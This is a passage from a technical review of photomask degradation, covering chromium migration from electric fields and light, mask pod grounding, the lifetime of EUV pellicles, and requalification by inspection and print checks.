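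Razman and colleagues attributed the difference to the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material, which they gave as 4.6 electronvolts for molybdenum silicide and 4.5 for chromium. In their formula, the field needed to start a discharge rises with the square of the work function, so the molybdenum silicide phase-shift mask would be only about 4% harder to break down. That difference is far too small to explain why the chromium failed below 50 volts at the narrowest gap while the molybdenum silicide survived 100, so some other property of the material probably matters more.

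The test also can't rule out the early stages of EFM. Migration on the chromium mask first became visible at about 600 volts per micrometre, 600 times the field at which Rider and Kalkur found it with a much sharper microscope and longer exposures. The test could therefore have missed slight migration on the phase-shift mask as well. The results are good evidence that the molybdenum-silicon film resists severe damage, but not that it is immune.

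Smaller gaps may offset some of this advantage. The EOS/ESD Association considers phase-shift masks more vulnerable than traditional chromium ones because their features are so small, whereas Razman's team compared the two materials at equal gaps. Phase-shift masks also usually keep chromium in the guard ring, next to the area where sparks are most common.

The chromium results also complicate Rider's forecast about sparks. The breakdown voltage fell as the gap narrowed, so sparks will become rarer only if the voltage induced by outside fields falls even faster.

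### Migration caused by light and moisture

In 2006, chromium started to appear in the clear openings of masks that had no history of electrical trouble. In *Cr migration on 193nm binary photomasks*, Bruley, Burr and colleagues (2009) compared new and defective masks and checked how the fab had used them. They found no accident or handling mistake that could explain the damage. They reproduced it in the laboratory with chromium, 193 nm light, electric charge and water vapour, and concluded that a mask would inevitably degrade if used under those conditions.

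Several observations helped distinguish this damage from EFM. Some of the affected masks had an almost continuous sheet of chromium with small holes in it. Such a sheet has few isolated pieces, so an outside field can't induce much voltage between them. The damage also increased with the amount of light the mask had received, and it was often worst in the middle of the mask, whereas EFM tends to be worst near the edge of the pattern.

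The "sun effect", with its bright centre and dim edges, looks more like EFM by that test. Engineers have also used the name for light-induced migration, which has added to the confusion. The two processes may not be entirely separate, since Bruley lists charge among the ingredients.

Some of the evidence that moisture plays a role came from how the fab assigned masks to scanners. It purged some scanners with humid air and others with dry air, and sent each mask to whichever scanner was free. When it kept each mask to one group of scanners, the masks degraded more slowly. Tests in a controlled chamber confirmed that switching between humid and dry air caused the most damage.

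Bruley's team suggested that light and water produce strong oxidants, which turn chromium into compounds that move easily. A competing explanation is that light loosens chromium atoms and water changes the glass so that they spread over it more easily, but this doesn't readily explain why switching is worse than steady humidity. Under both explanations, the remedy is to keep the mask dry in the scanner as well as in storage. Dry air slows the damage enough for normal production, so a fab that purges its masks to prevent haze already has part of the remedy in place.

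Another option is to avoid chromium. Franklin Kalk of DuPont told Levenson in 2008 that light exposure and the air inside the scanner mattered more than electric fields. He recommended an opaque film of molybdenum and silicon for critical masks. Servin, Belledent and colleagues reported in *193-nm radiation durability study of MoSi binary mask and resulting lithographic performance* (2011) that this film was less sensitive to radiation than chromium.

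Molybdenum-silicon films still age under the light, because they slowly oxidise. Dufaye, Thivolle and colleagues (2017), in *Study of aging behaviour on 193nm Phase Shift Masks*, exposed one of two identical chip patterns on a phase-shift mask to 10 kilojoules per square centimetre and left the other unexposed. In theory, that dose corresponds to more than 32,000 wafers. Holes on the mask shrank by about 11 nanometres, and the printed features changed by 2.5 nanometres. Oxide growth slowed in the second half of the exposure as the existing oxide shielded the film underneath.

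The change was small enough for the fab to manage on most features, but it narrowed the process window of the most critical ones. Masks in production aged more slowly than the test mask, which changed about as much after half the dose as a production mask did in 35,000 wafers. Dufaye and colleagues advised fabs to watch phase-shift masks carefully beyond 50,000 wafers, but that figure is not a limit on the mask's life.

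Cleaning had no effect on these line widths. The growth consists of the same elements as the film plus oxygen, and a cleaning solution has to leave the film intact. For chromium masks, Bruley's team found that cleaning didn't restore the line widths, whereas Dufaye and colleagues described a standard clean and a new pellicle as an effective remedy. Bruley's masks already had droplets of chromium on the glass, so cleaning may work only if the fab catches the growth early.

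### The dispute over grounding and pods

Electronics factories control static by grounding all conductors, so that no two objects can differ enough in voltage to spark. Fabs extended this practice to masks. The EOS/ESD Association's *Semiconductor Fab Electrostatic Charge Program Improvement Opportunities and Pitfalls* recommends replacing insulators near masks with grounded conductors or dissipative plastic, which conducts just well enough for charge to drain away, and sets a 20-volt limit for the mask itself. A voltage limit does less to prevent EFM, which depends on the field between neighbouring features.

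Rider has argued since the early 2000s that grounding a mask increases the risk of electrostatic damage. The chromium features sit on an insulator, so a ground connection at the edge of the mask can't drain charge from them, but it does draw any nearby electric field through the pattern toward ground.

He objects to dissipative pods because they don't fully block electric fields that change quickly. Charge in the plastic needs time to rearrange itself and cancel the field inside the pod, so it can cancel slow changes, but part of a fast change gets through. A field that switches on and later off outside the pod therefore reaches the mask as two short pulses. The plastic can also produce pulses itself. A mask-shaped sensor recorded two when someone unlocked the pod.

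*Electrostatic risk to reticles in the nanolithography era* (Rider, 2016) recommended combining insulating materials with metal shielding. A closed metal shell gives the most complete protection, because charge in metal moves fast enough to cancel even rapid changes in the electric field. In one test, a sensor detected no disturbance inside an all-metal pod, even while a tester rubbed the pod's plastic handle with a glove.

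Rider's employer sells mask-handling products, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but others have since accepted much of it. The EOS/ESD Association's 2025 white paper warns that grounding the guard ring promotes damage and that a dissipative pod gives almost no shielding from outside fields. SEMI, the trade association for chip-equipment makers, has a separate standard for masks, E163, which relies on shielding and ionised air instead of grounding.

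The remaining disagreement is mostly about the pod. The Association still favors grounded dissipative pods because they remove charge from their own surface. Rider considers the pulses they let through more dangerous than the charge they remove. Fabs saw fewer sparks after adopting these pods, but they introduced other precautions at the same time, and a fall in sparks is weak evidence about EFM. Comparing line widths on production masks kept for years in each type of pod would provide much better evidence.

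Ionised air can't replace shielding. It neutralises charge on exposed surfaces but doesn't reach the pattern under a pellicle, and a badly placed ioniser creates electric fields of its own. Static charge drains away more slowly in dry air, so a fab that stores its masks in dry air has more reason to shield them.

### EUV masks

The damage described so far depends on isolated pieces of metal on an insulator. The pattern on an EUV mask sits on a ruthenium cap and a mirror, which both conduct and so connect its features electrically. An outside field should therefore induce little voltage between neighbouring features. This is an inference from the mask's structure, and little published work tests it. The EOS/ESD Association's white paper includes a section on EUV masks and reports no electrostatic damage to them.

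The advice on grounding is also different for EUV masks. The glass base of an EUV mask separates the conducting mirror from a conductive coating on the back, which the scanner uses to hold the mask electrostatically. This coating is typically chrome nitride, according to a mask maker's *EUV masks* page. *Evaluation results of a new EUV reticle pod having reticle grounding paths* (Ota, Taguchi and colleagues, 2011) describes a pod from Canon, Nikon and Entegris that grounds both sides of the mask. The grounding is meant to prevent discharges and to stop charge from attracting particles, a serious problem for a bare mask.

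Inside the scanner, EUV light turns the low-pressure hydrogen gas into a plasma, which can charge ungrounded surfaces and trigger discharges at unusually low voltages. It is unclear whether this shortens the life of production masks.

### Why wafer counts predict this damage poorly

A mask shop may be able to repair a single spot where a spark removed metal or joined two lines. EFM is much harder to reverse because it affects many features at once, and a cleaning solution can't remove stray chromium without also attacking the chromium that belongs there. If the mask still fails after cleaning, the shop normally makes a replacement. Engineers tend to suspect haze first, so they may never learn that an electric field caused the damage, and they handle the new mask with the same pods and robots.

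The risk of electrostatic damage comes mainly from handling. A wafer carrier holds up to 25 wafers, so a fab that loads a mask afresh for every full carrier needs 400 loadings to print 10,000 wafers. Each loading involves unlocking, lifting and return to storage. A mask that prints 250 wafers per loading needs only 40 loadings, so with the same pods and equipment it would have a tenth as many chances of damage. Light-induced ageing, by contrast, increases with the number of wafers printed, though on chromium masks its rate also depends on how dry the fab keeps them.

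## How long EUV pellicles survive exposure

An EUV mask probably avoids most of the electrostatic damage that affects chromium on quartz, but its pellicle is far more fragile than the polymer membrane on a 193 nm mask, which can last for hundreds of thousands of wafers. Published figures for EUV pellicles range from a few hours of exposure to about 32,000 wafers, and most come from laboratory tests. A fab can usually replace a worn or broken EUV pellicle, so these figures indicate how often the pellicle needs replacing, not how long the mask lasts.

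### Why the membrane has to be so thin

No material is completely transparent at 13.5 nanometres, as ASML points out, so a pellicle maker can only save light by using less material. The share of light that passes through a film falls exponentially with its thickness:

T = e^(−μd)

T is the transmission on one pass, d is the thickness and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs. AnandTech's *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes* describes a 50-nanometre-thick ASML pellicle of polysilicon (silicon made of many small crystals) that transmitted 88%. By this formula, a film twice as thick would transmit 77%, and a film one micrometre thick only about 8%.

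Light crosses the pellicle twice, so the share that remains is the square of the film's single-pass transmission, or 81% for a film that transmits 90%. The one-micrometre film would leave less than 1%.

EUV pellicles are tens of nanometres thick, typically around 20 according to the University of Twente's *The science of breaking free-standing thin films* (2022). A full-size membrane has to cover the whole pattern, so it measures about 110 by 140 millimetres. At 20 nanometres thick, it is seven million times as long as it is thick. A sheet of kitchen film 10 micrometres thick would have to be 70 metres long to match that ratio.

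### Heat, hydrogen and pressure

The membrane heats up as it absorbs light. It works in a near-vacuum, where gas carries little heat away, so it cools mostly by radiation. Raymond Maas, ASML's product manager for pellicles, put the temperature at 600 degrees Celsius with a 400-watt light source, which was too hot for polysilicon.

Materials that help with heat often have other drawbacks. Silicon transmits EUV light best but is weak at high temperatures, according to *Study on ZrSi2 as a Candidate Material for Extreme Ultraviolet Pellicles*. Researchers tried adding ruthenium, which radiates heat well, but it reflected more EUV light than the 0.04% allowed for a pellicle. Light reflected by the pellicle can reach the wafer without touching the mask pattern.

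The scanner's hydrogen attacks the membrane chemically. Its pressure is only about 5 pascals, a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, but EUV light forms a plasma from it, which *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) describes as highly aggressive. The plasma contains hydrogen ions and radicals, which are reactive fragments, and these can convert the carbon in a nanotube pellicle into gases such as methane. Lowering the hydrogen pressure would protect the pellicle, but the hydrogen keeps the mirrors clean.

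A pellicle can also lose transmission without breaking. *Investigating the Degradation of EUV Transmittance of an EUV Pellicle Membrane* suggests that oxygen enters the film through tiny connected voids that form during deposition, and oxidises the material. As transmission falls, the scanner needs longer exposures and prints fewer wafers an hour.

These causes of damage can interact, so testing only one may miss their combined effect. *A couple of interesting EUV defect reports from SPIE this week* describes a 2025 experiment that exposed 50-nanometre silicon nitride films to hydrogen radicals and EUV light separately. The radicals caused no visible change. EUV light caused a few blisters at 50 degrees, none at 120 and many at 300, and the blisters formed suddenly. Much of the blistering at 300 degrees came from stress between the film and the material under it. A pellicle is free-standing,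 so it may not blister in the same way.

Pressure changes can damage the pellicle when a mask moves between air and vacuum on entering or leaving the scanner. *Transverse Deflection for Extreme Ultraviolet Pellicles* lists a requirement that the membrane bend by less than 500 micrometres under a pressure difference of 2 pascals. Over a full-size membrane, the total force is about the weight of three grams. Kang, Pollentier and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling strength and mechanical properties of CNT-based EUV pellicle*, list thermal expansion, uneven initial stress, plasma damage and thickness as other influences on the chance of rupture.

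The mask also reverses direction after each sweep, which happens more than four times a second at 160 wafers an hour and 96 fields per wafer. But a silicon membrane of this size weighs less than a milligram, so the acceleration should stress it far less than heat or a change in pressure would.

### Polysilicon, metal silicide and carbon nanotubes

ASML introduced EUV pellicles in 2016, according to *EUV pellicle scanner integration for N2 nodes and beyond* (2023). The first were polysilicon with protective caps, and ASML demonstrated 78% transmission under a simulated 175-watt source. Later versions raised transmission to 83% and then 88%.

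Besides absorbing EUV light, polysilicon reflects some of the deep-ultraviolet light that an EUV source also emits. In the Semiconductor Engineering discussion in May 2025, Micron's Ezequiel Russell said that the scanner therefore needs an extra filter, which reduces throughput by another 20%. With this filter and a pellicle that transmits 88% of the light on each of two passes, only about 62% of the light would remain.

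ASML next combined the functions of several layers in one film of metal silicide, a compound of metal and silicon. AnandTech reports 90.6% transmission for a prototype at 400 watts. The material is still fragile, but Shafikov, at the University of Twente, found that controlling the ratio of metal to silicon and the size of the crystal grains improved the films' mechanical performance.

The third type is a mesh of carbon nanotubes, which are one-atom-thick sheets of carbon rolled into tubes. The mesh stops particles despite its gaps. Imec, a Belgian chip research institute, has exposed nanotube pellicles with up to 97.7% transmission on an EUV scanner and found little effect on the printed image. An imec membrane also bent by about 80 micrometres under 2 pascals of pressure, within the 500-micrometre requirement. Russell expects nanotube pellicles not to need the extra filter, because they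 reflect less deep-ultraviolet light. They also transmit deep-ultraviolet light, so a fab can inspect the mask with existing deep-ultraviolet machines while the pellicle is on.

The main weakness of carbon nanotube (CNT) pellicles is that hydrogen damages them. A coating protects the carbon but absorbs some light. *Characterization of CNT based pellicles for EUV lithography* (Dias Lima, Ueda and colleagues, 2022) reports 97% transmission without a coating and 93% with one. Because light passes through the pellicle twice, the coated film delivers about 8% less light than the bare one, though still more than a metal silicide pellicle.

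| Membrane | Transmission on one pass | Light left after two passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 78–88% | 61–77% | Weak at high temperatures; needs a filter that costs more light |
| Metal silicide | 90–92% | 81–85% | Loses transmission and can break suddenly |
| Uncoated nanotubes | 95–97.7% | 90–95% | Hydrogen plasma erodes the carbon |
| Coated nanotubes | About 93% | About 86% | The coating absorbs light and only slows the erosion |

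### What endurance tests have found

Pellicle membranes lasted only hours in two tests published in 2025, which Chen reports and attributes to S&S Tech, a Korean pellicle maker. Under conditions matching a 400-watt source, the transmission of a metal silicide membrane fell from 92% to 90% after 4 hours, and the membrane broke after 5. A coated nanotube membrane lasted 13 hours in a scanner-like environment. Nanotubes had begun to degrade after 3 hours of exposure to hydrogen radicals.

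Light passes through the pellicle twice, which magnifies the silicide's small drop in transmission. The light remaining after both passes falls from 84.6% to 81%, so the scanner needs about 4% more exposure time to deliver the same dose, which is tolerable. The rupture an hour later is a bigger problem, because a fab that monitored only transmission would have had little warning.

An earlier result looks much better. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported that a full-size multilayer pellicle with more than 90% transmission could process 10,000 wafers at over 400 watts. The 2022 work and the 2025 silicide study may share authors, since each lists an M. Choi and a J. Hong. The difference is therefore more likely to come from different membranes or different ways of measuring endurance than from their pellicles getting so much worse in three years.

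imec's work is more useful in one respect, because it includes long exposures on a real scanner. Its researchers mounted two nanotube pellicles, with 89% and 95% transmission, on ASML's *NXE:3400* and exposed up to 3,000 wafers. The hydrogen plasma removed carbon, so the membranes became thinner and transmitted more light. A rising transmission can therefore be a sign of wear in a nanotube pellicle, whereas a silicide pellicle becomes less transparent with age. The change also affects line widths: if transmission rises from 95% to 96%, about 2% more light reaches the wafer.

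The team compared the erosion rate on the scanner with the rate in a laboratory test. Kang and colleagues at imec then studied how erosion affects strength. They used gas pressure to bulge small membrane samples before and after exposing the samples to a controlled plasma, and related the results to the movement of a full pellicle in the scanner. These results are a better basis for predicting rupture than transmission alone, because a membrane that is close to breaking can still transmit plenty of light.

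Dias Lima and colleagues reported that coated nanotube films survived a dose equivalent to 32,000 wafers at 600 watts. Two years later, *Multilayered EUV pellicle* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) still described it as challenging to keep a membrane stable for more than 5,000 wafers with over 90% transmission, and noted that nanotubes have trouble surviving hydrogen radicals. The 32,000-wafer result shows that a sample can withstand the dose in the laboratory, but not that a full pellicle would also survive thousands of pressure changes and stage movements.

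### Can hours of exposure be converted into wafers?

The simplest method is to multiply the hours by the scanner's output. Electronic Design gives 160 wafers an hour for a 400-watt source. At that rate, the published lifetimes compare as follows:

| Test, requirement or statement | Published figure | Equivalent at 160 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Metal silicide, 2025, as Chen reports | Broke after 5 hours | 800 wafers |
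| Coated nanotubes, 2025, as Chen reports | 13 hours | 2,080 wafers |
| Multilayer pellicle, Hong and colleagues | 10,000 wafers | 62.5 hours |
| Coated nanotubes, Dias Lima and colleagues | 32,000 wafers | 200 hours |
| Nanotubes, Russell in Semiconductor Engineering | Fewer than 10,000 wafers | Less than 62.5 hours |
| Requirement in *Transverse Deflection for Extreme Ultraviolet Pellicles* | More than 315 hours | More than 50,400 wafers |

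The test results differ by a factor of 40. Some of that spread must come from real differences between membranes, but the conversion is also unreliable because a scanner lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time.

If the strip covers a twentieth of the pattern's length, each point on the pellicle receives light for at most a twentieth of the time. A laboratory beam that stays on one spot would deliver the same dose 20 times faster, so 5 hours in the laboratory would correspond to 100 hours of production, or 16,000 wafers instead of 800. The 13-hour nanotube result would correspond to about 41,600 wafers. Chen treats the laboratory hours as production time and describes pellicles as lasting less than a day, which is right only if the test beam moved across the membrane as a scanner's does.

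Even at the same dose, a laboratory test isn't equivalent to exposure in a scanner. Erosion may depend mostly on how much plasma reaches the membrane, but heat damage depends on how hot the membrane gets and how often it heats and cools. At 96 fields per wafer, a pellicle goes through about 1.5 million sweeps while the scanner prints 16,000 wafers. A spot under a steady laboratory beam would heat up once and stay hot, so the test could overstate the damage from sustained heat and understate the damage from repeated heating and cooling.

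"Equivalent wafers" can also mean different things in different studies. Kim, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Molybdenum carbide pellicle for high-power EUV lithography*, used an infrared laser to reproduce the heating from exposing 3,000 wafers and tested resistance to hydrogen plasma separately. Dias Lima and colleagues used EUV light in a gas like the scanner's. Both approaches help to compare materials, but a membrane that survives 3,000 cycles of heating alone wouldn't necessarily survive the exposure of 3,000 wafers in a scanner.

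imec's method of measuring erosion in both places does support a conversion, but only for that process and similar nanotubes. No general rate exists, and a fab that wants to know how long its pellicles will last has to test them on its own scanners.

Pellicle lifetimes given as time in production are also hard to convert into wafers. Aki Fujimura spoke of replacing an EUV pellicle once a week, which is about 10,000 wafers at the scanner speed Chen assumes. silentvalue's *CNT Pellicles Explained* puts a current scanner at about 4,000 wafers a day, or 28,000 a week. Both weekly figures assume one mask stays in use all week. A mask for a product with smaller orders might take months to print as many wafers.

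The more cautious estimates for nanotube pellicles range from 5,000 wafers to Russell's figure of 10,000. The investor silentvalue cites about 5,000 from an ASML-related paper of late 2025, but this is second-hand, and silentvalue is betting on Canatu, a nanotube supplier that benefits if fabs need many replacements. Kang and Kim's team had considered 5,000 a difficult target. In May 2025, Russell knew of no one using these pellicles in high-volume production, so even the better-supported figures probably come from trials. Metal silicide pellicles have no comparable public figure from production. If five hours really meant 800 wafers, it would be hard to explain why a large fab would use them.

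### Which chip makers use EUV pellicles

Whether a fab uses a pellicle depends largely on how much damage a particle would do. A pellicle that leaves 81% of the light can reduce a layer's scanner output by about a fifth. Without one, a single particle in the wrong place could ruin every large processor on every wafer until the fab noticed. Those wafers may already have gone through weeks of processing, so a processor maker can reasonably give up some scanner time to protect them. Micron, whose memory chips have spare cells to replace faulty ones, has chosen not to use pellicles.

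Pellicle use is less clear at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced processors. Bits&Chips' *Imec develops carbon nanotube EUV pellicle* reports that TSMC had chosen to use EUV masks without pellicles to avoid losing light. ASML's pellicles transmitted about 83% of the light at the time. But TrendForce's *Samsung Accelerates Taylor Fab Ramp-Up* (2026) cites the Korean newspaper ETNews as saying TSMC began using metal silicide pellicles from Mitsui Chemicals in 2019.

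Both reports could be true if TSMC used pellicles only for some layers or products. The 2019 date for silicide pellicles is doubtful, however, because AnandTech's 2021 article describes silicide as a prototype and says that Mitsui would soon start supplying polysilicon pellicles in volume. TSMC may well have adopted pellicles in 2019 and changed to silicide later.

Samsung had still never used EUV pellicles in production by September 2025, according to a report by the Korean outlet TheElec, which Chen (2025) reposted as *Samsung does not use EUV pellicles*. When particles contaminated its masks, Samsung cleaned them or threw them away. It was then testing a coated nanotube pellicle from the Korean company FST for certain critical layers. The prototype met the requirements for transmission, heat and hydrogen, but particles from the frame were still a problem.

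In January 2026, TrendForce reported that Samsung had ordered 25 billion won (about $17.5 million) of pellicle equipment from FST for its new fab in Taylor, Texas. The machines can handle both silicide and nanotube pellicles. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Taylor Texas fab could herald a breakthrough for the chipmaker* describes them as production equipment for attaching, detaching and inspecting pellicles, but notes that Samsung hadn't officially confirmed the plan. Full production at Taylor was due in the second half of 2026. In Asia Business Daily's *FST Expected to Expand EUV Segment Based on ArF Pellicle Dominance* (April 2026), a broker still considered wider use of nanotube pellicles a possibility that could raise FST's sales.

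Suppliers are preparing for that possibility. According to Optics & Photonics News' *Imec and Mitsui Partner on Key EUV Lithography*, Mitsui aimed to bring imec's nanotube technology into production for the more powerful scanners of 2025 and 2026. TrendForce reported in May 2026 that the Japanese company Lintec planned to start mass production as early as that year, at about 10,000 sheets a year.

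That would be a large supply. silentvalue estimated that the Taylor fab would need about 2,000 pellicles a year, assuming 50,000 wafers a month, 25 EUV layers per wafer and 7,500 wafer passes per pellicle:

50,000 × 12 × 25 ÷ 7,500 = 2,000

Lintec's planned output could supply five such fabs. If each pellicle lasted only 800 wafers, Taylor alone would need almost 19,000 a year.

An EUV pellicle is expensive, but it adds little to the cost of each wafer if it lasts long enough. TrendForce puts the price at more than 60 million won, or about $42,000, compared with at most about 1 million won for an older type. Over 10,000 wafers, that is roughly $4 per wafer pass. If the pellicle lasted only 800 wafers, it would be more than $50, and the fab would also lose time to frequent replacements.

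### More powerful light sources

Stronger sources let a scanner print faster but heat the pellicle more. Electronic Design reports that raising source power from 400 to 500 watts increases output from 160 to more than 185 wafers an hour. *Towards a 1000W-compatible EUV pellicle* (van de Kerkhof, 2024) describes plans for 800 and 1,000 watt sources and considers both silicon-based composites and nanotubes as pellicles for them.

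A pellicle that cools only by radiation gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the absorbed power rises 2.5 times, as the source goes from 400 watts to 1,000, the absolute temperature would rise by roughly 26%. A membrane that reached 600 degrees Celsius at 400 watts would then reach about 825. The actual figure would depend on how much light the membrane absorbs and how well it radiates heat, and a better design could keep it cooler.

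How a stronger source affects pellicle lifetime depends on what wears out the membrane. If damage depends on the total light received, the membrane lasts fewer hours but exposes about the same number of wafers. If heat weakens the membrane, the number of wafers falls too. Results at 400 watts aren't enough to determine which will happen in a 1,000-watt scanner.

### What happens when a pellicle breaks

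Russell, who does not sell pellicles, warned that a broken nanotube pellicle shatters into countless pieces inside the scanner, which could stop production for a long time. An Electronic Design article linked to a nanotube supplier attributes such shattering to traditional membranes and presents nanotubes as the solution, but both types can clearly fail.

A mask may survive the rupture of its pellicle. ASML designed its EUV pellicle to be removable so that the fab can inspect the mask (Brouns, 2017, *Development and performance of EUV pellicles*). Once technicians have cleared off the fragments, the mask can go through the usual pellicle service. It is lost only if the fragments or the cleaning cause damage that the mask shop can't repair.

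Planned replacement carries less risk because the old membrane comes off whole. But in the Semiconductor Engineering discussion, Christopher Progler of Photronics said that EUV masks print far fewer wafers between pellicle replacements than 193 nm immersion masks do. He also said that each replacement costs much more and takes more work. Suppliers use different pellicle designs and mounting methods, so a mask shop can't rely on one standard procedure.

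A mask that prints 100,000 wafers with pellicles lasting 10,000 each would use ten pellicles and need nine replacements. If the pellicles lasted only 5,000 wafers, it would need 19. The extra replacements would reduce the total number of wafers the mask can print only if they damaged it, for example through the cleaning that goes with them.

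## Requalification and the particles that land on bare EUV masks

A mask that gets a new pellicle, or runs without one, may no longer print correctly, so the fab has to requalify it. The mask can't be used during requalification, and the time between checks affects how many wafers a defect can spoil before the fab notices it.

### What triggers requalification

Fabs requalify masks on a schedule and after certain events. In *Open issues in mask technology as EUV enters high volume manufacturing*, Preil and Westphal (2019) expected the schedule for EUV masks to depend on how many wafers the mask has exposed, how often it enters and leaves the scanner, and how long it spends in storage. Counting wafers alone would work badly for a mask that prints small batches, because such a mask is loaded many times and stored for long periods before it reaches the wafer limit.

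Events that call for a check include transport from the mask shop and cleaning, which can leave residue or damage the pattern. Fujimura said in the 2025 Semiconductor Engineering discussion that a fab also has to inspect the mask after every pellicle change, because something could have gone wrong.

The most urgent trigger is a defect that appears at the same place in every field on product wafers. The fab then has to stop using the mask and identify which wafers already have the defect.

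### Inspecting a 193 nm mask

A fab can inspect a 193 nm mask with its pellicle on, because the pellicle transmits the deep-ultraviolet light that the inspection machine uses. If the mask holds several copies of a chip, the machine can compare them and flag any differences. A mask that holds a single large processor has no second copy to compare, so the machine compares the pattern with the design data or with an image from an earlier inspection.

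In 2007, a direct inspection with pixels 90 nanometres wide took more than three hours, according to Zavecz and Kasprowicz. Pixels of that size divide a full field into about 1.7 trillion points.

Zavecz and Kasprowicz proposed a faster check for haze. The fab prints a test wafer with 15 exposures at different focus and dose settings, and measures nine sites in each. At about three seconds per site, the 135 measurements take less than seven minutes. They expected the check to reveal haze earlier than direct inspection. But the nine sites, each 50 micrometres square, cover less than 0.01% of the field, so the method would almost certainly miss a single particle.

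If the mask fails, it goes through the usual cleaning and pellicle replacement. Technicians then inspect it again, because a particle trapped under the new pellicle could settle on the pattern, where it would be in focus. A test print confirms that line widths are still within limits.

### Inspecting an EUV mask

A fab can inspect an EUV mask directly with deep-ultraviolet light, an electron beam or EUV light.

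Deep-ultraviolet inspection machines are modified versions of those for 193 nm masks, and they collect the light that the mask reflects. Their resolution is limited because their wavelength is about 14 times that of an EUV scanner. Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues, in *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography*, compared this to inspecting a 193 nm mask with infrared light of 2,760 nm. These machines also miss some flaws buried in the mirror. That matters less when requalifying a mask than when inspecting a new one, because buried flaws date from manufacture, and a fab requalifying a mask is mostly looking for particles and deposits on the surface.

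An electron beam gives a much sharper image, but a single-beam machine would take too long to search a whole mask, according to evaluations cited by Miyai and colleagues.

Actinic inspection uses the same EUV wavelength as printing, so it shows the mask much as the scanner images it. Lasertec, a Japanese company, launched the first actinic inspection machine for patterned EUV masks in 2019. In tests by Miyai's team at Lasertec, the machine detected flaws less than 20 nanometres wide on the mask. Simulations suggested that these flaws would change the size of a printed contact hole by slightly less than 10%. The machine can also inspect through a polysilicon pellicle, which blocks deep-ultraviolet light.

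Inspection machines that use EUV light are expensive. In the 2025 discussion, Progler said that their cost is spread over relatively few EUV masks, which makes each inspection expensive. Fabs may not need EUV-light inspection for every mask, though. Glen Scheid, operations manager at Micron's mask centre, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV* (2024) that some EUV patterns don't need such high resolution and that 193-nanometre inspection was still improving.

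Inspection with EUV light can itself damage a mask. Juschkin, Wack and Westphal (2020), in *Source performance metrics for EUV mask inspection*, worked out how bright the light source in an EUV inspection tool should be. It has to provide enough light to detect more than 1,000 photons for each of 20 to 30 trillion pixels within a few hours. If the light is too intense, it heats the mask's mirror until the molybdenum and silicon layers begin to mix, which lowers reflectivity. They set a limit of less than 0.1% change in reflectivity over 25 inspections.

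The machine must also avoid dropping particles on the mask. Juschkin and colleagues at KLA gave a rate of less than 0.1 particles per inspection for one of the company's optical machines. If a fab inspected a mask after every 1,000 wafers, a rate of 0.1 would add one particle per 10,000 wafers, as many as ASML's target allows the scanner to add.

### Print checks

Instead of inspecting the mask, a fab can search a test wafer for repeating defects, which engineers call a print check. Levinson and Brunner, in *Current Challenges and Opportunities for EUV Lithography*, described the procedure in 2018, when no EUV pellicle fit for volume production was on sale:

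1. The fab exposes a group of product lots (batches of wafers) and then a check wafer designed to make defects easy to find.
2. It inspects the check wafer. If no defect repeats, it releases the lots for further processing.
3. If a defect does repeat, the fab cleans the mask and prints another check wafer. It continues until the mask passes.
4. It also checks the product wafers already exposed and reworks the bad ones, which means stripping off the resist and printing the layer again.

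Rework is possible only until the fab etches the pattern into the wafer. The procedure therefore protects the product best if the fab holds the lots until the result arrives, but this slows production.

A contributor to the SemiWiki forum wrote that a dirty mask needs at least three rounds of exposure: one to find the defect, one to confirm that cleaning removed it, and one to print the product. Levinson and Brunner called the procedure highly disruptive. Chip makers used a similar procedure in the early days of stepper lithography, before pellicles were widely available, and returned to it for bare EUV masks.

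The check works because mask defects repeat at the same position in each field and most other defects don't. EUV printing leaves random flaws all over a wafer, partly because each small feature receives relatively few photons. If the inspection machine caught a faint mask defect in only 10% of the fields, it would still find it about nine or ten times on a 96-field wafer. Random flaws would almost never recur that often at the same position.

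Faint defects are still a problem. Miyai and colleagues considered it extremely challenging to find wafer defects that change a feature's size by only 10%. Lasertec had a commercial reason to stress this because it sold the competing method. KLA, which sells wafer inspection machines, had the opposite interest. In *EUV is changing Fab Economics. The Forecasting Problem*, the analyst Dan Hutcheson reported that KLA had chosen not to develop an EUV-light machine, although chip makers wanted one, and recommended print checks as more practical. Lasertec's machines were nonetheless booked into the following year, so some customers wanted to inspect the mask itself.

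A print check includes every effect of the scanner and can be done with the mask still in the scanner, but it uses scanner time and doesn't show what the defect is. Direct inspection shows whether the defect is damage that needs repair or a particle that cleaning might remove. Preil and Westphal expected fabs to need both methods.

### How often particles land on a bare mask

A particle that lands on a mask during use or handling is called an adder. ASML measures the rate of adders by inspecting a mask before and after exposing wafers. In an example from *Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners* (Van de Kerkhof, Cloin and colleagues, 2019), a mask had three new particles after 750 wafers, or 40 per 10,000 wafers, the usual unit.

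| Source of figure | Date | Rate | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, as Chen reports | 2015 | Up to one a day | Reported by a user |
| Juschkin and colleagues | 2016 | 120 per 10,000 wafers | Scanner performance at the time |
| ASML, in van de Kerkhof and colleagues | 2019 | Fewer than one per 10,000 wafers | Target for volume production |
| Micron, as Chen reports | 2025 | One per 20,000 wafers | Assumption in a study of mask life |

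The SK hynix figure is hard to compare with the others because it is given per day instead of per wafer. At Chen's pace of about 10,000 wafers a week, one particle a day is about seven per 10,000 wafers. Scanners were slower in 2015, so the rate per wafer was probably higher, but it is unlikely to have reached the 2016 figure of 120. The two sources may have counted particles of different sizes.

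Such low rates are also difficult to measure. The number of particles that land in a short test varies so much by chance that three in 750 wafers could come from a scanner with a true rate anywhere between about 8 and 117 per 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a scanner meets ASML's target would take about 30,000 wafers in a row with no new particles. Each measurement in ASML's records covered between 1,000 and 10,000 wafers, so many measurements must be combined to show that a scanner meets the target. By early 2019, van de Kerkhof and colleagues described performance as approaching the target.

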